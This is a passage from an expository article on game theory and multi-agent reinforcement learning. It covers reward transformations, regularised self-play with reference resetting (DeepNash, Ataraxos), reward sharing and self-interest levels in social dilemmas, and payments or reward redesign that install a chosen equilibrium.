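| Altered dilemma with offset | Cooperate | Defect |
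|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is a zero-sum game with the same equilibrium, mutual defection. In the altered dilemma, the players could raise their total payoff from 2 to 6 by cooperating, but in the zero-sum version cooperation cannot increase their total.

For two players with two actions each, one number per player is enough to classify the game. That number is the player's advantage from its first action over its second when the other plays its first action, minus the same advantage when the other plays its second. It is 1 − (−2) = 3 for both hunters and −2 − (−1) = −1 for both players in the usual prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies it is 4 for the first player and −4 for the second. If the two numbers have the same sign, the game is a weighted potential game and no affine change makes it zero-sum, as in the stag hunt and the usual dilemma.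 If they have opposite signs, an affine change makes the game zero-sum. If both are zero, as in the altered dilemma, the game belongs to both classes, and if only one is zero, it belongs to neither. With more actions, there are more conditions to meet for each class, and most games belong to neither. Tewolde notes that efficient methods also exist for rank-1 games, in which the sum of the two payoff tables is a matrix of rank 1, and that affine changes allow these methods to be used on more games as well.

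Any game becomes zero-sum if the designer adds a dummy player who has a single action and receives minus the sum of everyone else's payoffs. In the stag hunt, the dummy gets −8 when both hunters choose stag, −4 when both choose hare and −3 when they choose differently. It never makes a choice, so the hunters' equilibria don't change.

Adding a dummy player with one action and payoff −[u₁ + u₂] makes the game zero-sum but no easier to solve. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, but with the dummy added, the hunters can each gain 2 by moving together from hare to stag while the dummy loses 4. The total payoff is now zero in every cell, so the bracket in the exploitability formula disappears, but the formula gains a term for the dummy's best response. Because the dummy has only one action, that term equals its actual payoff, −[u₁(x, y) + u₂(x, y)], and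 the loss has the same bumps as before. This construction works for every two-player game, so finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one of any two-player game.

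## Why do solvers of zero-sum games alter rewards and then undo the change?

Linear programming can solve a two-player zero-sum game exactly if the whole game fits in a computer's memory. Full-scale poker is too large for this, as is Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. Programs for such games usually learn by self-play, in which they play against themselves and shift probability towards actions that did well. If the equilibrium requires randomising, self-play tends to circle it without reaching it. Adding a penalty to the reward stops the circling but also moves the equilibrium, so the designer needs a way to remove the penalty.

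### Why learning circles

In the game below, the column player pays the row player the amount shown.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 1 |

Let x be the probability of Top and y the probability of Left. The row player gets 2y from Top and 1 − y from Bottom, so Top is better by 3y − 1. For the column player, Left is better by 1 − 3x. Both players are indifferent only when x = y = 1/3, which is the game's only equilibrium.

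Suppose the row player plays Top with probability x, the column player plays Left with probability y, and both probabilities start at 1/2. The row player shifts towards Top and the column player away from Left. Once y falls below 1/3, Top is the worse choice, so the row player shifts away from it. When x then falls below 1/3, the column player shifts back towards Left, and the cycle repeats.

In replicator dynamics, which is multiplicative weights with infinitesimally small steps, each player's log-odds L(x) = log(x/(1 − x)) change at a rate equal to the advantage of its first action. So L(x) changes at the rate 3y − 1 and L(y) at the rate 1 − 3x. To measure distance from the equilibrium, take the Kullback–Leibler divergence

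D(p, q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)),

which is zero when the policies p and q are the same and positive otherwise. The row player's divergence, D(equilibrium, current policy), changes at the rate (x − 1/3)(3y − 1), and the column player's at the rate (y − 1/3)(1 − 3x). These two rates always add up to zero. The total divergence is 0.113 at the start and stays 0.113 forever, so the players travel round a closed loop. Real learners take steps of finite size, overshoot a little each time and spiral outwards, as Garrido-Merchán's rock-paper-scissors players did.

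Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that almost every learning run keeps returning close to where it began. The result holds in a large class of games with hidden information, for a family of learning rules that includes replicator dynamics. The proof assumes an interior equilibrium, one that gives every action some probability. Learning then preserves volume, so a set of starting points can change shape but can't contract onto the equilibrium. The set also stays bounded, and these two facts together imply the recurrence.

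Averaging the policies over time still works when the probabilities fit in a table, but there is no simple way to average policies represented by neural networks. Methods that train a second network to imitate the average need a lot of stored data. One such method, neural fictitious self-play, kept two datasets that were 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game. Designers therefore want last-iterate convergence, where the policy at the end of training is itself close to an equilibrium.

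### A penalty that pulls learning inwards

Perolat and colleagues change the reward of each player i to

rᵢ′(a) = rᵢ(a) − η log(πᵢ(aᵢ)/μᵢ(aᵢ)) + η log(π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ)/μ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ)),

where μ is a reference policy and η, the penalty weight, is positive. The first added term charges a player for choosing an action more often than the reference does. On average the charge is η·D(πᵢ, μᵢ). The second term hands the player whatever its opponent was charged, which keeps the game zero-sum.

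In a one-shot game, the second term depends only on the opponent's strategy, so it doesn't affect the player's choices. In a game with several moves it can, because a player can steer towards positions where its opponent incurs a large penalty. Perolat and colleagues also give a version without this term, which works beyond two-player zero-sum games. It divides the penalty by the probability that the other players' actions lead to the current position, which makes it harder to estimate from samples.

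In the example, the penalty subtracts η[L(x) − L(μ)] from the rate at which L(x) changes, and the same for y. Call the new resting point (x̂, ŷ). The divergence from that point now changes at the rate

−η(x − x̂)(L(x) − L(x̂)) − η(y − ŷ)(L(y) − L(ŷ)).

The terms that couple the players cancel, as before. The remainder is negative except at the resting point, because L increases with its argument, so the players spiral inwards. Perolat and colleagues prove that with their second version the divergence shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηt), where t is learning time. A heavier penalty therefore gives a faster guaranteed rate.

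A larger η also moves the resting point further from the true equilibrium. With η = 1 and a uniform reference, learning stops where L(x) = 3y − 1 and L(y) = 1 − 3x, at about (0.52, 0.36), which is the game's logit quantal response equilibrium with λ = 1. The row player chooses Top too often there, and a column player could exploit this to hold the row player's average payoff to 0.48 per game instead of 0.67. With η = 0.1, the resting point is (0.36, 0.31), much closer to (1/3, 1/3), but the guaranteed speed is ten times lower.

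### Resetting the reference

The designer can avoid this trade-off by solving the penalised game, making its solution the new reference, and solving again. The table shows these steps for the example with η = 1. The last column gives exploitability in the original game.

| Policy | Top | Left | Divergence from equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.113 | 0.50 |
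| First solution | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.074 | 0.25 |
| Second solution | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.051 | 0.20 |
| Third solution | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.036 | 0.17 |
| Equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The column player's probability falls below 1/3 and keeps falling for a while because the solutions still curve around the equilibrium, but the total divergence drops at each stage. Perolat and colleagues prove that it drops by at least D(new solution, old reference), summed over the players. In the first stage that sum is 0.039, which equals the fall from 0.113 to 0.074. The divergence can therefore stop falling only when the solution equals its own reference. The penalty is then zero, neither player can gain by deviating, and the policy is an equilibrium of the original game.

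Near the equilibrium, each reset in this game removes about 30% of the remaining divergence. With η = 0.5, a reset would remove about 64%, but each stage would take longer to solve.

The proof assumes that every stage is solved exactly and that all the game's equilibria are interior. Perolat and colleagues conjecture that the second condition is unnecessary. Large games are unlikely to meet this condition, since a good player gives the worst moves zero probability.

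The argument also requires the coupling terms to sum to zero or less, a condition called monotonicity. Two-player zero-sum games satisfy it, as do games where each payoff is the sum of a part set by the player's own action and a part set by the others' actions, like the altered prisoner's dilemma where defecting always gains 2. The stag hunt doesn't satisfy it. Starting from a uniform reference with η = 1, both hunters settle on stag 20% of the time, then 4% after one reset and under 1% after two. They do reach an equilibrium of the original game, but it is the one where both hunt hare.

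Perolat and colleagues tested the method with a neural network on Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker with 936 distinguishable situations. Lowering η gradually from 1 to 0.05 brought total exploitability down to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for neural fictitious self-play. Learning sometimes diverged with smaller final values of η. With resets, it converged even when η was very high, which reduced the need for tuning.

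### When to reset

In practice a program solves each stage only approximately, and it usually resets the reference after a fixed number of steps. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation*, point out that a fixed schedule can end a stage when the current policy is poor and make that policy the next reference. They work with regret matching, which chooses actions in proportion to how much more each would have earned so far, and counterfactual regret minimisation, which extends it to games with hidden information. Their penalty is based on the squared distance from the reference.

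Their program monitors exploitability during training. If exploitability has halved since the best earlier reference, the program resets the reference at once and doubles the usual penalty weight, to speed up convergence near a good reference. If exploitability has improved by less than that after a set number of iterations, the program resets the reference with the usual weight. If exploitability hasn't improved after twice that number, the program resets the reference and halves the weight, so that the policy can move further.

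Ren and colleagues also discount old regrets. They illustrate why with a single agent that has three actions, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1,000,000. If the agent starts by choosing uniformly, the first two actions have regrets of 333,334 and 333,333, and the agent then takes 471,407 iterations to settle on the first action. With discounting, it takes 970.

On random zero-sum games with ten actions per player, the adaptive versions converged faster than every rival tested, reaching errors around 10⁻¹⁶. They were also best on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the bidding game Goofspiel. The exception was Liar's Dice, where every version of counterfactual regret minimisation almost exactly reached the equilibrium within 20 iterations. That game has a strict equilibrium, in which no player randomises, so there was no mixed equilibrium for the strategies to cycle around. The best setting there reset the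 reference at every iteration, which makes the penalty zero.

The paper describes the convergence as linear, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor each time. Its argument shows that the error halves with each successful reset, but doesn't bound how many iterations each halving takes. The method also has to compute exploitability, which requires finding best responses in the whole game. This takes little compute in Leduc poker but is infeasible in Stratego.

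### Stratego

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) scaled up reference resetting in DeepNash, a DeepMind agent. Stratego hides far more information than poker, so the search methods that had worked in poker were impractical. DeepNash learned by self-play, without search or human games. It trained on the penalised reward for a fixed number of steps, made the resulting policy the new reference, and moved gradually from the old penalty to the new one. Because its network gave every legal move some probability, the designers also removed very unlikely moves, both late in training and during play.

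The convergence proof doesn't cover a neural network trained on samples, so the evidence for DeepNash is how well it played. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the games site Gravon and came third in the site's rankings.

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) dispute how much the Gravon result shows. They have a stake in the question because they built a rival agent, but they give concrete reasons. Most strong players had left Gravon by 2022, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, which they could have probed for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and the losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

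The Stratego agent Ataraxos also penalises departures from a reference policy, but it never resets the reference. For moves, the reference always picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. Its designers remove the distortion this penalty causes by lowering the penalty's weight during training. When they lowered it too slowly, the agent's play stayed underdeveloped. When they lowered it too fast, the agent improved quickly at first, then became predictable and stopped learning. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, who knew that it wouldn't adapt to him. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1.

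Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, and used about 160 million games instead of 5.5 billion. This comparison can't show that lowering the weight is better than resetting, because Ataraxos also has a different network, a much faster simulator and a search procedure during play.

The search procedure provides a cleaner test of penalties. Before each move, Ataraxos samples the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out candidate moves and makes one more penalised update to its policy. Its Elo rating was 2,218 with this search and 2,095 without. When the penalty for moving away from the trained policy was removed, the rating fell to 1,733, because the search exploited quirks of the network that other opponents don't share. Removing the penalty for moving away from the random reference lowered the rating only to 2,174, a drop within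 the margin of error.

### Announcing policies

A penalty can also make hidden information easier to handle. In chess, the value of a position depends only on what happens next, but with hidden information it also depends on the strategies the players used to get there. Suppose two partners win if they choose the same side of a coin, and the second can't see the first's choice. If the first chooses heads with probability p, the second can win with probability max(p, 1 − p), but it can't tell which side to choose without knowing p.

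Nayyar and colleagues showed in 2013 how to remove this difficulty when all players share a payoff. The players announce their policies as they play, but not their private information. Everyone can then work out the same probabilities for the hidden facts and use them as a visible state. The team now faces a single-agent decision problem, and an optimal solution that doesn't randomise translates back into an optimal joint policy for the original game. In the coin game, the first partner announces "always heads" and the second follows.

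*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) explains why this fails between opponents. In the game of Top and Left, suppose the row player must announce its policy first. Its best announcement is Top with probability 1/3, since the column player would exploit anything else. The column player then loses 2/3 on average whatever it does, so always choosing Right is as good a reply as any. These two policies are an equilibrium of the game with announcements, but not of the original game, where the row player would answer "always Right" with "always Bottom" and get 1 instead of 2/3. With announcements, that switch wouldn't help, because the column player would see it and switch to Left.

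The row player's announcement is a Stackelberg commitment. In a two-player zero-sum game, the leader's commitment is also an equilibrium policy, but the follower's reply need not be. Sokota and colleagues prove that the resulting pair of policies can be as exploitable as any pair in the game.

The failure arises because the column player has many equally good replies, and adding a penalty leaves it only one. With η = 1 and a uniform reference, the row player's best announcement is 0.52 and the column player's only best reply is 0.36, the same pair that solves the penalised game without announcements. Sokota and colleagues prove that the games with and without announcements correspond in this way whenever the penalised objective has a unique equilibrium in every subgame, that is, from every stage of public information onwards. The penalty of Perolat and colleagues guarantees this uniqueness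 for any positive weight, provided the reference gives every action some probability.

The solution is still shifted, but the designer can make the shift as small as they like. Exploitability is at most ηT|log ε|, where η is the penalty's weight, T is the number of moves in the game, and ε is the smallest probability in the reference. In the example, where T = 2 and the reference is uniform, a weight of 0.01 keeps exploitability below 0.014. Sokota and colleagues solved the announced game for a rock-paper-scissors variant in which any round with scissors counts double. Without a penalty, the policies stayed highly exploitable in the original game. With a fixed penalty they ended slightly exploitable, and with a shrinking penalty their exploitability went to zero.

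This gives a simpler basis for planning during play. Earlier poker programs needed extra mechanisms to avoid the same failure, such as requiring a player to follow its search result for the rest of the searched part of the game without replanning. The reduction is less useful when players have a lot of hidden information, because the visible state has to contain a probability for every possibility. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands for each player, while a Stratego player can arrange its pieces in more than 10³³ ways.

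### Do solvers need the penalty?

Self-play on an unchanged reward circles an interior equilibrium, and resetting provably reaches one in the games the theorem covers. Optimistic methods instead leave the reward alone and extrapolate from the latest change in payoffs, and researchers have proved last-iterate convergence for several of them. According to Ren and colleagues, the proofs require step sizes so small that these methods are slow in practice, and larger steps often perform worse.

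Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, challenged the need for specialised algorithms in general. They wrote code that computes exact exploitability for five games with between 6 and 27 million distinguishable situations, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They compared seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs, trying 50 settings for each algorithm and game and retraining the best five with ten new random seeds each.

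Three generic policy-gradient methods did best, with similar results. One was PPO, a standard method that limits how much each update can change the policy. DeepNash's algorithm matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and the other three specialised methods did not beat them either.

The generic methods also penalise predictable play. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next policy π to maximise

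expected payoff − α·D(π, ρ) − D(π, πₜ)/s,

where ρ is a fixed reference, πₜ is the current policy and s is a step size. PPO has similar parts: a bonus for randomising, which acts like the first penalty with a uniform reference, and a cap on the size of each update. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that PPO performed badly in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had set this bonus at the low levels usual for single-agent problems. Their own search scaled the default settings up or down by powers of two, so it never tried a bonus of zero.

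The results are therefore evidence that resets aren't needed, but they don't show whether learning can work without a penalty. Even the evidence on resets is limited. Rudolph and colleagues stress that four of their five games are alike and that all the algorithms were still improving when training stopped at 10 million steps. Resets take several stages to show their benefit, so a short run may understate it.

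The agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* provides similar evidence at a larger scale. It was trained using PPO with a bonus for randomising and no resets, and it won 189 games to 67 against the player whom the game's community considers the best ever. Replacing the bonus with penalties for deviating from several hand-written policies brought no improvement. A running average of the network's weights beat the latest policy by 65 Elo points on average after the early part of training, and by 32 near the end. None of these matches measures exploitability, since an agent can beat every human and still lose to an opponent trained specifically against it.

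*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gives the first proof that a generic policy-gradient method in self-play converges to a penalised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The guarantee is for the best iterate, meaning that some policy reached during training is close to that equilibrium, but it may not be the last. Because the penalty shifts the equilibrium, a designer who wants the original one still has to shrink the penalty or reset the reference policy.

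## How can rewards be changed so that a chosen outcome becomes the equilibrium?

Reward changes that preserve a game's equilibria can't make a new outcome an equilibrium. To make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a designer has to give the agents rewards that depend on their own actions and that later rewards don't cancel. These rewards can come from the other agents, an outside party, or a rewritten reward function.

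The same tools are useful when the target is already an equilibrium but is not the only one. In the stag hunt, for example, a designer may want to keep mutual stag as an equilibrium and remove mutual hare.

### Sharing rewards

Suppose each of two agents keeps a share s of its reward and passes the rest to the other. An agent whose own reward is r₁ then ends up with s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₂, where r₂ is the other's reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 if it cooperates and 5s if it defects, so cooperating is at least as good when s is at most 3/5. Facing a defector, it gets 5(1 − s) if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so cooperating is better when s is below 4/5. Cooperation is therefore dominant when each agent keeps at most 3/5 of its reward. (At exactly 3/5, an agent facing a cooperator is indifferent.)

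Reward sharing isn't a positive affine transformation, because the added amount (1 − s)·r₂ depends on the agent's own action. An agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2 and lowers the other's reward by 3. With s = 3/5, it keeps 1.2 of the gain and bears 1.2 of the loss, so the two cancel. If both cooperate, each passes on 1.2 and receives 1.2, so neither agent's total changes.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call the largest share that agents can keep the game's symmetrical self-interest level. A high level means that agents need to give only a little weight to each other's rewards. Adding the same constant to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive factor, doesn't change the level. Adding offsets that depend on the opponent's action can change it, because they alter how much one agent's action affects another's payoff.

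In the stag hunt, full sharing gives each hunter half of the pair's total, so the hunters have the same incentives as in the pooled stag hunt. Stag becomes the better choice once the partner hunts it with probability above 1/6, down from 2/3. If the hunters' initial policies are drawn uniformly at random and each hunter follows its own payoff gradient, they reach mutual stag in 17/18 of cases, up from 2/9.

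But mutual hare is still an equilibrium. To make stag dominant, each hunter would have to keep at most 1/3 of its payoff, and so care more about its partner's payoff than its own. Willis and colleagues don't count this game as a social dilemma, because a hunter who switches to stag beside a hare hunter lowers the pair's total from 4 to 3. In their stag hunt, mutual hare gives each hunter only 1, and stag is dominant even if each keeps 2/3.

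### Sharing with the right agents

With more than two agents, it matters who receives the shared reward. Willis and colleagues built two dilemmas for three agents. In both, defecting earns an agent 1 and cooperating produces a total of 3 for others. In the first game the other two agents split the 3, and in the second it all goes to the next agent in a ring.

If every agent divides what it gives away equally, the self-interest level, the largest share of its reward each agent can keep, is 3/5 in both games. An agent that keeps a share s gives up s by cooperating and gets back 3 × (1 − s)/2 from those it helped. In the ring, half of each agent's gift goes to someone whose choice doesn't affect it. If each agent instead passes 1/4 of its reward to the one agent that can help it, cooperating returns 3 × 1/4, the same 3/4 that defecting would earn, so each agent can keep 3/4. When the benefits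 are spread evenly, this targeting doesn't raise the limit above 3/5.

The gap widens with the number of agents, n.

| Who benefits when an agent cooperates | Largest share kept, equal gifts | Largest share kept, targeted gifts |
|---|---|---|
| The next agent in a ring | 3/(n + 2) | 3/4 |
| Everyone, with nearer agents benefiting more | 3/(n + 2) | Falls towards 3/7 |
| Everyone equally | 3/(n + 2) | 3/(n + 2) |

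With ten agents, equal gifts leave each agent a quarter of its reward, but agents arranged in a ring can keep three quarters. If the benefits of each agent's cooperation are spread thinly over many agents, the agents must give away almost all of their reward under any such arrangement.

For an arbitrary dilemma, a linear program finds the transfers that maximise the smallest share any agent keeps while ensuring that no agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do. This condition must hold for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the others' choices, so the program grows exponentially with the number of agents, n. Willis and colleagues solved a 17-agent game on a laptop in 86 seconds, and each extra agent roughly tripled the time.

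### Self-interest levels in Markov games

No one can write down the payoff table of a Markov game with thousands of steps, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level by training agents. They used three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test games. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties and never regrow once it is bare. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between mushrooms that reward the eater and mushrooms that reward others.

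The agents first trained alone, then in progressively larger groups, without sharing rewards. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four kept the apples growing, while groups of five to seven stripped the patches. Willis and colleagues then lowered the share of its own reward each agent kept in stages, training for 9,000 episodes at each stage with five random seeds. They took the level to be the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured. Starting from selfish policies makes this a demanding test, because the agents have to leave a bad equilibrium rather than just avoid one.

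| Environment | Total reward, one stage before the level | Total reward at the level | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 295 (keeping 0.33) | 540 (keeping 0.29) | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 4,173 (keeping 0.29) | 4,613 (keeping 0.25) | 0.25 to 0.29 |

Equal sharing among seven agents would leave each with 1/7 (about 0.14) of its own reward, so agents in both groups could keep about twice that. An agent that keeps 0.25 values an apple it picks twice as much as one picked by any other agent. In Clean Up, one agent became a full-time cleaner that picked no apples and got its reward from its share of the others' harvest.

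These levels are rough. The Clean Up estimate depends on a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. The result at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, so the usual threshold of 0.05 would have moved the level up a stage. The method also tests whether one learning algorithm escapes selfish play, which is weaker than proving that cooperation is dominant. Even the cooperative groups in Commons Harvest earned less in total than a single agent working alone, which suggests that they were still coordinating poorly.

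Reward sharing didn't help in Externality Mushrooms. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so an agent that eats the kind that rewards everyone benefits later when others eat them too. Selfish agents could already gain by doing this, but they learned to do it only when agents were added to the group gradually. Their failure was largely a learning problem, although it looked like a conflict of interests, so changing the incentives was the wrong remedy.

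### Promises and their price

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, studied how an outsider who cannot change a game's rules or fine anyone can influence it by promising non-negative payments that depend on everyone's actions. They assume only that agents avoid dominated actions, that the outsider can see the actions, and that the agents trust the outsider to pay.

In the stag hunt, the outsider can promise a reward of 3 to any hunter who hunts stag alone. If the other hunter chooses hare, stag now gives 0 + 3 = 3 and hare gives 2. If the other hunter chooses stag, stag gives 4 and hare gives 3, as before. Stag is now dominant, so both hunters choose it. Neither hunts stag alone, so the outsider pays nothing.

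In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates would gain 2 by defecting. To make both agents cooperate, the outsider must therefore pay each of them at least 2 when both cooperate, for a total of at least 4. It must also promise at least 1 to an agent who cooperates while the other defects, but it never has to pay this because both agents cooperate.

Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that this pattern is general. The price of a target z, in which no agent randomises, is

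k(z) = Σᵢ max over xᵢ of [uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z)].

The smallest payment that implements an outcome z is its exploitability, because the designer has to cover what each agent could gain by deviating alone. Promises attached to other outcomes can be arbitrarily large, since the agents never reach those outcomes. A designer who can make credible promises therefore pays nothing exactly when z is already a Nash equilibrium, and otherwise pays in proportion to how far z is from being one. If the designer can also impose fines, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires no payment, because a fine large enough to deter defection is never incurred.

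If the outsider would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest promise is NP-hard. *Game Implementation* (2022) corrects an earlier claim that the problem is also in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Payments can be arbitrary real numbers, and nobody had shown that the best ones can always be written in few enough digits to check quickly.

### Paying agents who are still learning

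Learners don't switch to a dominant action at once, so while they explore, the outsider has to pay out on some promises that would cost nothing if they switched immediately. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) asked how much this costs. They assume only that each agent has no regret, meaning that its average shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight shrinks to zero.

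No fixed total budget is enough for every length of play. If the outsider in the stag hunt has 300 to spend, two learners could hunt different animals for the first 100 rounds, collect the 3 each time until the budget runs out, and then hunt hare forever. Their total regret would stay bounded, so the no-regret assumption allows this.

The outsider can steer the agents to the target with a total payment that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It pays each agent a small bonus for playing its part of the target and compensates it for losses caused by other agents' deviations. When agents repeat a one-shot game for T rounds, the average payment and the distance from the target both shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/4), up to constants, so the bound halves when the number of rounds increases sixteenfold.

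Steering is harder in games with several moves if the outsider sees only the moves that the agents made, and not what they would have done at other positions. Making the target dominant may then require payments at positions that the agents reach even when they follow it, so those payments do not shrink over time. Zhang and colleagues proved that no constant cap on the payment per round suffices in general. Steering is possible if the cap grows with the length of play, though the guaranteed rate slows to T^(−1/8). Payments alone can fail to steer agents to an equilibrium in which they randomise, so the outsider may also have to recommend actions.

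### Redesigning the payoff table

A designer who controls the rewards can raise or lower any of them. The task is then an optimisation problem: given original rewards R° and a target, find new rewards R that

minimise cost(R, R°), subject to the target being the equilibrium under R and every reward staying within set bounds.

How much the rewards must change depends on how the change is measured and which kind of equilibrium is required. If the measure is the sum of all changes to the payoff table, making mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma takes a total change of 4, which is the exploitability of mutual cooperation. For example, the designer could lower the lone defector's payoff from 5 to 3 for both agents, or slightly further so that each agent strictly prefers to cooperate when the other does. Mutual defection would remain an equilibrium. Making cooperation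 dominant also requires closing each agent's gap of 1 when the other defects, which raises the total to 6.

*Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also considers a measure that weights each reward change by how often agents following the target behaviour reach the changed cell. Both redesigns score zero on this measure, because cooperating agents never reach the altered cells. If there are no original rewards to stay close to, the designer can instead maximise the agents' total return or the return of the worst-off agent.

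McMahan and colleagues require the equilibrium to be strict, meaning that an agent does worse if it alone deviates, because an indifferent agent may drift away from the chosen outcome. This rules out every Nash equilibrium in which an agent randomises. A correlated equilibrium can be strict even when the agents' actions vary, as when a coin flip tells two hunters which animal they should both hunt.

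If a change to an outcome's payoffs counts against the designer only when that outcome occurs, the designer can leave the target outcome's payoffs alone and change all the others. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) gives a formula for this. Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs kept between 0 and 5, the formula produces the following table.

| Redesigned dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
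|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Defect | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the other agent does, and mutual cooperation still gives each agent a reward of 3. The designer incurs a cost only in rounds when an agent defects. If the agents' regret grows in proportion to √T, as it does under a standard algorithm for learners who see only their own payoffs, then the number of these rounds and the designer's total cost also grow at most in proportion to √T.

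The formula works only if each agent's target payoff lies strictly between the lowest and highest payoffs allowed. If the target gives an agent the lowest payoff, no other outcome can be made worse for it. In that case, Ma, Wu and Zhu start from a game in which the target gives a higher payoff and move the rewards back towards the original target payoff, slowly enough that the total incentive grows faster than the agents' regret.

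### Targets in which agents randomise

In *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest change to the rewards of a two-player zero-sum Markov game that makes a chosen pair of policies the only equilibrium and puts the first player's expected return within a chosen range. The chosen policies can be mixed.

In the game where the column player pays the row player 2 for Top and Left, 1 for Bottom and Right, and 0 otherwise, the row player earns 2/3 on average at equilibrium. A designer may want both players to play each action half the time without changing that average. If the two zero payments stay at zero, the other two must be equal for the players to mix evenly, and each must be 4/3 to keep the average at 2/3. Lowering the 2 and raising the 1 to 4/3 changes the payments by 1 in total, the smallest total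 change that meets both goals.

A mixed target can be the unique equilibrium only if, in each state, both players use the same number of actions. If the row player mixed two actions and the column player three, the column player's three probabilities would have to satisfy only two equations, one making them sum to 1 and one making the row player's two actions equally good. The column player could then shift its probabilities slightly without giving either player a reason to deviate, which would create a second equilibrium. A deterministic target always meets this condition, because each player uses one action in each state.

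The designer must also make the actions in use equally good and all others strictly worse, and ensure that the equations for the probabilities have a single solution. With the target policies fixed, the value of every later state is a linear function of the rewards, so the conditions on payoffs are linear even in a Markov game, but the single-solution condition is not. Wu and colleagues' method, Relax and Perturb, drops that condition, requires unused actions to be worse by a small margin, and solves the remaining convex problem. It then adds a small random perturbation that restores uniqueness.

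The perturbation is needed because a game can satisfy the relaxed conditions and still have more than one equilibrium. Suppose every payoff is 0 and the designer wants both players to mix rock, paper and scissors evenly. The unchanged payoffs satisfy all the relaxed conditions, but every joint policy is an equilibrium. Adding a tiny multiple of the usual rock-paper-scissors payoffs makes the even mixture the only equilibrium.

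### Rewards from a short list

Many rewards can take only a few values, such as win, draw and loss, or a grade from A to F. *The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires the new reward table to use only values from a given list. Its target outcomes are joint actions in which no player randomises.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the designer needs at least three different reward values. The row player must earn less if it alone leaves the target outcome, and more if the column player alone leaves, so the target's payoff must lie strictly between two others. This is impossible in a game that allows only wins and losses, but adding a draw is enough to make it possible. A target installed this way is also the only Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium.

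In a general-sum game, two reward values are enough to make a chosen outcome the equilibrium. The designer gives each agent the higher value when it takes its target action and the lower value otherwise, which makes the target action dominant. Han and colleagues aim for dominance here because a strict Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game may not be the only one, as in the stag hunt.

Restricting payoffs to a short list of allowed values can require larger changes. Suppose a redesigned prisoner's dilemma may use only the original payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5. To make cooperation better against a cooperator, the designer has to change each agent's payoffs by a total of 4, for instance by lowering 5 to 1. To make cooperation better against a defector, the designer can swap the 0 and the 1, a change of 2. The changes for both agents add up to 12, compared with just over 6 when any number is allowed.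 However, the short list has an exact optimum. When any number is allowed and preferences must be strict, a slightly smaller change always works, so solvers have to pick a margin by which the preferred action must be better.

Han and colleagues' algorithm finds the optimum for a given target by trying each allowed value as the target's payoff and working out the best values for the other cells. They tested it on random zero-sum games with six actions per player and ten allowed values. In every trial, the target was the only equilibrium, and the solution had the same cost as the one found by a general-purpose integer program.

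### Who chooses, and who has to agree

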